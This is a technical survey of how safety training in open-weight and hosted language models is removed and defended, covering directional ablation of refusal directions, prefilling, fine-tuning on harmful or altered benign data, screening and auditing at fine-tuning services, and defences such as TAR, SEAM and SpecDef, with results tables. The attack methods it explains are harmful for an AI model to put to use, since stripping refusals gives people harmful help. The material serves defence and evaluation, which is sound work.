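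A fine-tuning attacker takes small steps $\Delta\theta = -\eta g_a$, where η is the step size. Each step changes the loss on ordinary tasks by approximately $g_b \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\,(g_a \cdot g_b)$. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ point in opposing directions, this loss increases, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it becomes more harmful. Directional ablation also changes the weights, but it computes the change from activations and never uses $g_a$, so opposing gradients give no particular reason to expect the edit to damage the model.

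Wang and colleagues tested attacks they call adaptive. An *adaptive attacker* knows which defence the developer applied and adjusts to it. Their attacks are all forms of fine-tuning that mix harmful examples with ordinary ones, add a term that protects ordinary abilities, or perturb the gradients at random. An attacker who knew how SEAM works could make a simpler adjustment and avoid fine-tuning altogether. The *Immunization* paper comes close to this point when it advises anyone whose defence relies on attackers using gradient methods to try to break it with, for example, Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives. But Newton's method would still minimise a loss on harmful examples.

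Kuo and colleagues identified the assumption behind these choices, which is that an attacker has to teach the model its harmful behaviour. *Immunization* states it almost in passing when it describes the attack as starting from a model "without harmful capabilities".

Readers can often check this assumption against a paper's own baseline results. In Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments, the undefended Llama 3 8B model correctly answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions before any attack, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The score shows that much of the relevant background was already in the weights. It doesn't show that the model could help anyone build a weapon, because the questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind, not the dangerous details themselves. Since the model has already learned this background, a defence for it has to erase the knowledge or keep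 people from reaching it.

Defences against directional ablation can have the opposite weakness. Muhamed and colleagues plant a decoy signal in a model's weights so that an attacker computes the wrong direction. They explicitly assume that the attacker knows about the defence and can read the weights, record activations and edit the model, but does no gradient fine-tuning and has no copy of the model from before the defence. The assumption that the attacker has no earlier copy is restrictive. The researchers suggest that downstream distributors could apply the defence before releasing models, but if the original model is already public, an attacker can download and edit that instead.

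Leaving an attack off the list doesn't always matter much, though. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models against fine-tuning and activation perturbations, but their list of tampering attacks doesn't include directional ablation. Their safeguard depends on the model not knowing certain biology, and removing a refusal direction wouldn't teach it that biology, so the omission is minor, though it would be serious in a paper about refusal.

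### Defeated, bypassed or out of reach

People often say that an attack "broke" a safeguard, or that the safeguard "held", without specifying which of three different verdicts they could mean.

A safeguard is *defeated* if an attack it was supposed to withstand succeeds with no more resources than the argument for the safeguard allowed. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other researchers' tests, the best methods last only several hundred steps. If a developer claimed resistance to 5,000 steps and the safeguard fails after 300, the claim was wrong.

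A safeguard is *bypassed* if the attacker gets harmful answers by a route that the argument for the safeguard didn't cover. Using directional ablation on a model trained only to resist fine-tuning doesn't test how well it resists fine-tuning, so the safeguard may still do everything its developers promised. Another bypass that needs no training data is *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that prefilling worked to some degree on every open-weight model tested.

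If an attack defeats a defence, the developer has to improve the defence or give it up. If the attack bypasses it, improving the same defence may be wasted effort, because a model that withstands ten times as much fine-tuning could be just as easy to edit. The developer then needs to add a defence that covers editing or make a narrower claim.

Finally, a safeguard may *hold because the attacker lacks the access*. On a hosted fine-tuning service, for example, refusals survive directional ablation because customers can't attempt it; the data filter does nothing to prevent it. Keeping the weights private is enough protection for many companies, but only until someone publishes or steals them. A tester with full access has to try the edit to find out whether the model itself resists it.

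Whether an attack defeats a safeguard or bypasses it can depend on how broadly one reads the safeguard's claim. Tamirisa and colleagues use "tampering attacks" for attacks that directly modify the weights, and call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it stays effective against a broad range of strong attacks. By that definition, a weight edit that removes refusals from a TAR model defeats the safeguard. But they also say that they consider only fine-tuning, and under that narrower claim the edit bypasses the safeguard. Researchers comparing methods may reasonably prefer the narrow reading. A company or regulator told that a model is "tamper-resistant" will probably read the term broadly, so an assessment should record the exact claim next to the verdict.

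## Screening data at fine-tuning services

Controlling harmful data makes most sense at a hosted fine-tuning service, where customers who can only upload examples cannot perform directional ablation. But fine-tuning on data that a screen would not flag as harmful can still remove a model's refusals, so a provider needs other checks too.

### The path of a fine-tuning job

A travel company might upload a few hundred sample conversations to get a chatbot that writes in its house style. The provider can look for misuse at every stage, starting before the upload.

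A fine-tuning service can decide whom to serve, for instance by asking for identification or accepting only established customers. The customer guides *Supervised fine-tuning*, from OpenAI, and *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, from Microsoft, don't list an identity check among the safeguards. OpenAI has narrowed access anyway, because it is closing its self-serve platform. Since May 7, 2026, it has turned away organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers won't be able to start new jobs. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains how to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Microsoft promised existing customers that they could keep training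 GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026.

When the data arrive, a classifier reads them. Microsoft checks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. Customers can't change the threshold. Those four categories don't name fraud or other illegal advice. OpenAI's screen rejects a dataset if too many examples violate its usage policies, according to Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. (An API is the interface through which a customer's software uses the service.) If $f(x_i)$ is 1 when the classifier flags example $x_i$ and 0 when it doesn't, a screen like this rejects a dataset of *n* examples when

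$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) > \tau$$

where τ is the number of flagged examples that the provider tolerates.

The provider then trains the model using a method it chooses, though the customer may adjust a few settings. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* lists three common ones: the number of passes over the data, a multiplier on the size of each training step, and the number of examples per step. The guide recommends leaving all three unset at first so that OpenAI can pick defaults based on the size of the dataset. The training method affects safety because some ways of training on the same examples destroy far more refusals than others.

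After training, the provider tests the model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including illicit advice, threats and self-harm instructions, and blocks it if too many answers fail in any one category. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and withholds it if the rate of harmful answers exceeds an acceptable level. Microsoft says that a customer who pauses a job also gets a usable copy only after the safety evaluation. Neither company's guide gives the thresholds or the rates at which the tests miss harmful models or block harmless ones.

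Providers can continue monitoring once the model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the company's safeguards. Google Cloud describes output filters that work independently of the Gemini model, some of which customers can't configure. These are general safeguards, and neither company explains there how they apply to tuned models. In principle they suit tuned models well, because fine-tuning changes the model but not a separate filter.

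### What customers can't reach

Directional ablation, which removes a refusal direction from a model's activations or weights, is not a step in this sequence. The customer only sends and receives text. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research and policy, writes in a policy brief that closed providers let users update a model without directly accessing its parameters. Microsoft states that customers can't download models they have fine-tuned for its serverless service, and Google hosts the tuned Gemini model on its own platform.

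A data-free weight edit doesn't defeat data screening, but screening can't stop someone outside the provider who has the weights, because that person has no reason to upload data. If the service tunes an open-weight model, this problem exists from the start, since a customer whose dataset fails the screen can download the model and edit it at home. Screening still keeps the provider's own machines from producing a harmful version, which may matter to the provider, but it doesn't prevent someone from producing one elsewhere.

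Keeping the weights private is not enough if customers can read and change activations. The OpenAI and Microsoft guides describe no way to do either, but other services may differ, and a provider should check its whole product. A customer who can only read activations could compute a refusal direction but could not remove it. *Steering*, which means changing activations while the model runs, would let the customer remove it. A service that let customers record activations and subtract any vector they chose would therefore allow the whole attack without any training data. A provider could make steering safer by limiting customers to directions that it has tested.

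Some services might also accept a ready-made low-rank correction instead of training examples, and the weight edit has that form. If the base model is open-weight, a customer could compute the correction elsewhere and upload it, leaving no training examples to screen.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken refusal. Two studies from 2026 examine how far this weakening can go, and they disagree about the effect of ordinary data.

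In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, then tested it on harmful requests collected by Qi and colleagues. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. After low-rank fine-tuning on the same number of examples, the rate was 2.4%.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
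|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0 |
| Low-rank, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 |
| Low-rank, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 |

The headline result is less alarming for a hosted service because the model also lost almost 14 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after 100 examples, and a customer would probably complain. Damage alone doesn't explain the lost refusals, though. Under the same procedure, Qwen 2.5 7B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU score fell by fewer than five points. Low-rank tuning is closer to what a service would want to sell, and its danger grows with the size of the dataset. At 5,000 examples, the Llama model complied with nearly half of the harmful requests and was still about as capable as before, while Qwen complied with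 only 9.1%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial losses of safety after low-rank tuning on school mathematics problems, although they were smaller than after tuning on harmful data.

The damage does not come only from a few unusual examples that a provider could remove. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this by choosing the Alpaca examples that earlier methods rated least likely to interfere with safety. Attack success rates were mostly lower than with random examples, but they stayed above 52% in every case and were higher than with random examples in one. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can remove openly harmful examples, but benign ones that weaken safety tend to pass.

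Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberate attack in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*. They altered 1,000 Alpaca examples without adding harmful content and fine-tuned 13 open-weight models on them. A judge rated 92.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to a set of harmful requests as safe before the fine-tuning, and 39.4% after it. Fine-tuning on the unaltered examples lowered the share only to 79.4%, so the alteration caused most of the drop.

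That last figure is hard to reconcile with the other study. One team found that 100 ordinary examples made the model unsafe on about three quarters of the requests, and the other found that 1,000 made it unsafe on about a fifth. Both changed all the weights of the same model, but they used different versions of Alpaca and different judges, and quite possibly trained at different intensities. Neither result shows how much ordinary data weakens safety in general. That depends on the method, so a provider has to measure the effect of its own.

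Guo, Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned three closed models, two from Google and one from OpenAI, through the makers' own services. They used the full altered dataset of about 52,000 examples, so the "1,000 samples" of the title applies only to the open-weight models. Safe answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 97.0% to 52.1%. For the open-weight models, the researchers had avoided low-rank tuning because it failed to change refusals in some of them. This is one more reason to think that a provider's choice of training method gives real protection, though evidently not enough here. Some models lost a good deal of ordinary ability after training on the altered data, while others kept nearly all of it.

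### Judging examples one at a time

Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that providers can't solve the problem with a better classifier if it is *pointwise*, meaning that it judges each item separately. They say an attacker can teach a model something harmful through a pattern that runs across many examples, each a normal exchange that an honest customer might have uploaded.

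Under the screening rule above, a more accurate classifier doesn't help if the attacker's examples, taken singly, look just like honest ones. If the classifier flags a proportion *p* of honest examples, it flags the attacker's at the same rate, so the expected number of flags in a dataset of *n* examples is *np* for both customers. Lowering τ enough to catch the attacker would turn away honest customers about as often. The two datasets differ in how their examples relate to one another, which a sum of separate verdicts doesn't measure.

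The same reasoning applies to a filter that reads one conversation at a time while the model is in use. Davies and colleagues tested both kinds of filter. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted their attack data, and the tuned models answered multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation that the company's policies forbid. The researchers also built a stronger monitor that looked for policy violations and anything suspicious. It caught earlier attacks that hid their content but missed the new ones.

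These were multiple-choice questions, with 61 in one test set and 39 in the other. Picking the right option is very different from giving someone usable instructions, and the researchers note that some of their answer keys may be wrong. The demonstration shows that the gap exists on a real service, but it is less clear how much harm it could allow.

### Auditing the whole job

Providers can check more than single examples because they have the whole dataset, the original model and the tuned one. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave all three to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to rate the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. The agent could read examples, question both models, and run a standard set of harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to suspicions it formed from the data, which matters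 because some attacked models behave well until a request takes a form that only the attacker knows.

The test covered eight attacks from the literature and five harmless jobs, with 20 audits of each. Ordinary content moderation of the data caught none of the attacks, so the rates below are for hard cases and are weak evidence about crude ones.

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
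|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions to both models, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions to both models, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

When the researchers allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected more attacks by combining the data with a safety test of the model than by using either alone. When they allowed no false alarms, adding the adapted test still helped a great deal, but adding questions and the standard test lowered detection from 18.1% to 1.9%. Of the methods tested, the standard safety test alone is closest to what OpenAI and Microsoft describe for tuned models, and it detected about a fifth of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The companies' actual tests may do better or worse.

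The false-alarm figures rest on little data. Each row has 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate is a single audit. Allowing that one false alarm raised detection with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%. The 100 audits also cover only five datasets, too few to represent the variety of a real service's customers. Egler and colleagues also had a second agent review ten separate audits before deciding, using only the data and questions to the models. Detection was 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. Repeating audits therefore seems to be a good use of a provider's money.

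Even if the false-positive rate really were 1%, it would be a burden. At a service with 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, an auditor with a 56.2% detection rate would catch five or six of the malicious jobs and also flag about 100 honest customers, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. A provider could send flagged jobs to a person for review, but it could hardly ban every customer whose job was flagged.

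Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model tuned on a low-resource language sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully, and its creator meant no harm. Egler and colleagues count that job as harmless because they are trying to detect attackers. A provider concerned with the model's behavior, regardless of its creator's intent, might reasonably hold it back. Other alarms lack this justification. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model for planning data analysis had failed the safety tests after training on a dataset that had previously passed with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

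Providers can also compare the two models' activations, which customers can't see. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, runs the same prompts through the original and tuned models and takes the difference at one layer:

$$\Delta \mathbf{h}(x) = \mathbf{h}_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}(x)$$

A second network, trained on the original model's activations, splits this difference into features. The method discards the features that mostly reflect writing style and uses the squared length of what remains as the score. It needs no examples labelled as harmful. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the score almost perfectly separated clean models from ones tuned on data containing 1% harmful medical advice. A method that checked the models' answers for harm detected nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%. Tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random text produced no signal.

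The models were small, with at most two billion parameters, and for one of the four, Parekh's own formula predicts trouble below about 4.5% contamination. A more important gap here is that Parekh did not test the score on harmless data that weakens refusal. Because the score was built to react to harmful content and ignore harmless tuning, it might miss fine-tuning jobs that use such data. Methods that react to every change have the opposite problem, and *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which compares the two models' outputs, acknowledges that changes from benign fine-tuning are hard to tell from poisoning.

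A determined attacker can work around wider checks as well. Davies and colleagues report that they could extend their attack to make detection across many samples harder. Checking an account's entire history would give the provider more evidence than checking one job. It would also help because OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already tuned. If the provider compares each model only with the one before it, several small losses could add up without any single job failing.

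### Putting refusals back

If the provider can repair the model, it doesn't have to identify the attacker. It controls the training, so it can mix safety examples into the customer's data or add them afterwards, and the customer can't remove them.

In experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, restoring refusals after fine-tuning took very few safety examples. Ten brought the attack success rate back to 0% after tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000. General test scores mostly held up, although one model lost over ten points on a reading test. The researchers think so few examples are needed because harmless tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact and disrupts only the late computation that turns recognition into refusal. As evidence, they copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original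 preference for starting with a refusal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that activation almost completely determines the next word in any model. The success with ten examples is more persuasive, since so few could hardly teach a model what is harmful.

Some evidence also supports mixing safety data into training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several low-overhead measures against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Interleaving carefully chosen safety data gave the best overall result, and the models could still learn the customer's task. *RefusalGuard* instead protects the structure in the activations that supports refusal during fine-tuning, and models kept much more of their safety after tuning on mathematics.

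These methods work best when fine-tuning weakens safety by accident. Guo, Chen and colleagues repaired models fine-tuned on ordinary data, and an attacker who expects the repair may choose data that survive it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that a provider may detect a loss of safety without knowing which examples caused it, how the model changed, or whether the customer will tune the same model again. Repair still takes few enough resources that a provider could apply it to every job by default and then test the repaired model, without having to decide which customers are malicious.

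### What a provider should check

A provider should first list everything besides text that a customer can obtain or change. If the list includes weights, activations, unrestricted steering or uploaded corrections, the provider has to test directional ablation through each of those routes, and the quality of its data screen does not affect the result.

If customers can only upload examples, the main experiment is simple. The provider takes datasets that pass its screen, most of them ordinary customer data and some built by a trusted team to weaken refusal, and tunes a separate copy of the model on each with the service's own method. The experiment should include the largest datasets and strongest settings that customers may choose, because low-rank tuning looked safe at 100 examples and much less so at 5,000. The provider then gives the same harmful requests to the original and tuned models,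 with the outside filters switched off. Screening alone is not enough if any of these datasets produces a model that complies clearly more often than the original and still does ordinary work well.

Repeating the experiment with every safeguard on shows how much the rest of the service makes up for what data screening misses. The provider should count legitimate jobs blocked as well as harmful models caught, and should test far more than five kinds of legitimate job. If no dataset weakens the model, that result applies only to the datasets and settings tested, and the provider has to repeat the test whenever it changes the base model or adds a training option.

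## Training models to resist harmful fine-tuning

A fine-tuning service can screen a customer's data and repair the tuned model afterwards. A developer who publishes a model's weights can do neither, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release. In *tamper-resistant training*, the developer further trains a model that already refuses harmful requests, to try to make an attacker who later fine-tunes it on harmful examples either make little progress or ruin the model.

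Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences. Kuo and colleagues chose two, TAR and SEAM, as representative. TAR simulates the attack during training and trains the attacked model to stay safe. SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning damages everything else the model can do. Neither was designed to stop someone from editing the weights directly, although TAR makes the edit less effective in some tests.

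### TAR: rehearsing the attack

TAR starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and trains it further using two nested loops. The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would. Tamirisa and colleagues used 64 steps of this fine-tuning in their experiments. The outer loop measures how unsafe the copy has become and changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

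Calculating that change exactly would be very expensive, because the attacked weights depend on the original ones through all 64 steps. TAR takes a shortcut. It writes the attacked weights as θ + δ, where δ is the total change that the attack made, and treats δ as a constant. Moving θ by some amount then moves the attacked weights by the same amount, so the program can compute a gradient at the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original. With *K* simulated attacks, each outer step is

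$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[\frac{\lambda_{\text{TR}}}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \delta_k) + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right]$$

where η is the step size and the λs again set the balance between safety and usefulness. The second loss has two parts, both computed on harmless text *x*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta; x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

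The first part is the usual next-token prediction loss. The second penalises any difference between the model's residual-stream activations, *h*, and those it had before this training began.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ matters a great deal. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues tried making the attacker's own loss as high as possible, but the model learned to produce a very high loss only for the first few steps of an attack, after which the loss quickly fell. They got better results by training the attacked copy towards high entropy, which means spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. This eventually held the simulated attacker back for the whole run. For refusal, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss computed on pairs of answers to the same request, which is low when the attacked copy favours the refusal over the compliant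 answer.

TAR worked best at suppressing knowledge. Llama 3 8B trained with TAR answered an average of 35.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly after up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and guessing would score 25%. Models defended with four other methods scored between 61.3% and 66.0% after attack. Some attacks still worked against TAR, including some forms of low-rank fine-tuning and fine-tuning at some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered.

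The results for refusal were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test prompts on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The improvement was less than nine points, and the model's score on a test of conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Directional ablation attacks refusal, so these results matter more here than the better-known biosecurity results.

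### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

Besides the term that sets the harmful gradient $g_a$ against the ordinary gradient $g_b$, the complete loss that Wang and colleagues minimise has two others:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{refusals}}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

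Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on an answer *y* to a request *x*, and α and β set the balance between the terms. The "unlearning" term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$, raises the loss on harmful examples. An attacker then needs more fine-tuning steps, and each extra step damages the model further. The logarithm keeps this term from overwhelming the others. The "utility preservation" term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$, trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that training on these refusals preserved ordinary abilities better than training on ordinary examples did.

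The self-destructive term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$, is hard to minimise directly. It already contains gradients, so finding its own gradient requires second derivatives. For a model with *d* weights these form a *d* × *d* matrix called the Hessian, which is far too large to store when *d* is in the billions. SEAM needs only the product of the Hessian with certain vectors, and it estimates each product by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

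$$H_a v \approx \frac{g_a(\theta + \epsilon v) - g_a(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

The error shrinks as ε shrinks, until rounding error outweighs the gain. In experiments, values of ε that were much too large or too small degraded the model's performance before the attack or weakened the self-destruction.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama 2 7B. Before any attack, the defended model averaged 50.8% on four general benchmarks, close to the original's 51.6%. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples at learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The model stayed mostly safe at low learning rates. At the highest rate, its benchmark average fell below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. When they trained a version without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$, attacks no longer hurt its general performance, so that term causes the self-destruction.

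Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its benchmark average stays above 30%. No attack in their main series achieved both, but one elsewhere in the paper narrowly did. For that test, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with data from the others. The gentlest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and left the benchmark average at 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the same attack took the undefended model to 27.1%. But the result suggests that an attacker who trains gently, on a subject the defender did not anticipate, can make the model a little more harmful without triggering the collapse. The paper leaves to future research attacks that pursue one harmful task while protecting general ability.

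Three other defences often appear in comparisons. RepNoise, the method proposed in *Representation Noising*, pushes a model's activations on harmful examples towards random noise. Vaccine trains a model so that its handling of safety examples changes less when its activations are perturbed, as they are during harmful fine-tuning. Booster looks for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress.

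### Why a slower attack doesn't stop an edit

Suppose a model had a single weight *w*, refused harmful requests at *w* = 0 and answered them at *w* = 1. A defender has flattened the attacker's loss so that its slope between the two points is only 0.001. Gradient descent moves the weight by the slope times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, each step covers

$$0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001$$

and the attack takes 10,000 steps. Someone who already knows that *w* = 1 gives a compliant model can open the file and write in a 1. The slope has no effect on how long that takes.

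Directional ablation goes straight from one set of weights to another, so the intermediate weights don't matter.

TAR's loss measures safety at the points θ + δ that fine-tuning reaches, not at the edited weights, and SEAM's gradients are not particularly relevant to the edit either. A defence against the edit would have to change either the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts or the connection between that difference and refusal, because the edit uses both.

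Tamper-resistant training might still do one of these by accident, because RepNoise works on activations, and TAR and SEAM change the weights that produce them.

### What slowing the attacker can achieve

The attacker in the toy case could also arrive in one step of gradient descent by raising the step size from 0.1 to 1,000. Attackers usually can't take such large steps because of *curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes. Where curvature is high, a long step overshoots and the loss goes up.

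Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use this fact to build a theory of tamper-resistant training. They treat it as an attempt to control how fast fine-tuning converges, meaning how many steps it needs. A standard bound for gradient descent gives the number of steps *k* needed to bring the size of the gradient down to ε:

$$k \geq \frac{L^2\, \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

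Here $\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert$ is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's target weights, and *L* is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. A defender can therefore make *k* larger by increasing the distance or the curvature. Rosati and colleagues think increasing the distance is unpromising, because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. A third option is to trap the attacker's training in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare and hard to find in deep networks.

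The remaining option is to increase the loss's curvature. SpecDef does this by greatly increasing the largest *singular values* of some weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It then inserts an extra layer after each of these matrices to undo the added stretching. For example, if a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 1, SpecDef might change these factors to 2,000 and 0.001. The output is the same, but if the loss is a squared error, its curvature with respect to the second factor is now a million times greater, so a stable step must be about a million times smaller.

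An attacker who understands the trick can undo it, in this case by multiplying the two numbers together again. Rosati and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of methods that control convergence, including their own, an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast fine-tuning with a linear increase in the model's size. They conclude that future defences will have to work in some other way. They still consider slowing fine-tuning useful where nobody is trying to defeat it, for example to prevent accidental misuse.

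The theorem concerns attackers who fine-tune. Directional ablation involves no training, so there is no convergence to slow down, and an attacker who uses it doesn't need the theorem. In SpecDef, each altered matrix and its extra layer together compute what the original matrix did, so the activations that reach the rest of the model are the same apart from rounding. An attacker can therefore still compute any refusal direction that could be computed from those activations before the defence.

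### Results against fine-tuning

Rosati and colleagues tested several of these defences on Llama 3.1 8B against the attack they were built for, counting how many training steps it took to restore the model's biosecurity knowledge. The TAR model initially answered 29.0% of the biosecurity questions correctly. At four of the five learning rates reported, it passed 60% within 66 to 126 steps. At the fifth, the gentlest, it reached only 30.7% after 510 steps. RepNoise failed in 30 to 40 steps at the same four learning rates.

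Those figures are far from the 35.2% average that Tamirisa and colleagues reported after attacks that mostly ran for 500 steps. The two groups used different versions of Llama 3 and different attacks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the gap fits the pattern that Casper and colleagues describe, in which defences last much longer in their developers' tests than in other people's. If the claim is that TAR withstands hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, these attacks defeat it in the sense used earlier.

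In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest test, which focused on refusal. They ran 40 trials of each attack on each model, varying the attack settings, and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on lost ability. They measured ability on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Their harmfulness score gives credit for answers that are specific and convincing as well as compliant. Without the limit, some attacks scored well by producing models that complied with every request but retained little knowledge. Qwen3 8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

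The worst-case scores were above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters. The five defended models were all versions of Llama 3 8B, with weights released by the defences' own developers, so faulty reimplementation can't explain their failures. TAR was the most effective defence, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12.

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, on three base models each. Their results against malicious attacks were hardly better:

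- Booster stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's average harmfulness on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B.
- A version of Vaccine that protects selected layers cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1, and average harmfulness after attacks was still at least 0.70.
- TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

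The defences did better against a weak attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned the defences' settings, Booster reduced the harmfulness score of the attacked Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR reduced that of the attacked Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, all of these models had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82. This suggests the defences could be useful on hosted services, where the provider limits the training and a data screen may let a few harmful examples through. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to use the weak attack.

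None of these figures includes directional ablation. The *TamperBench* paper mentions removing refusal directions in its survey of attacks, and says that the toolkit implements each type of attack it surveys. But eight of the nine attacks in the experiments are forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth perturbs the model's internal representations while it runs. The omission is unfortunate because one of the five defended models, ReFAT, was trained specifically to resist removal of the refusal direction. It doesn't weaken the main finding, since another attack could only raise the worst case, but it means the benchmark doesn't show which defences withstand a weight edit.

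### Results against directional ablation

Kuo and colleagues filled part of that gap. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama 3.1 8B and several smaller models on a public dataset from Anthropic. Their TAR training simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, far fewer than the original 64, so TAR's developers might have produced a more resistant model.

The researchers then computed refusal directions from prompts and removed them from the weights. For the 8B models, they tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as a success if any variant produced a harmful answer. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who keeps many edited copies, and a single copy would usually succeed less often. They also tried prefilling the start of the answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on three standard test sets.

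| Test set | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
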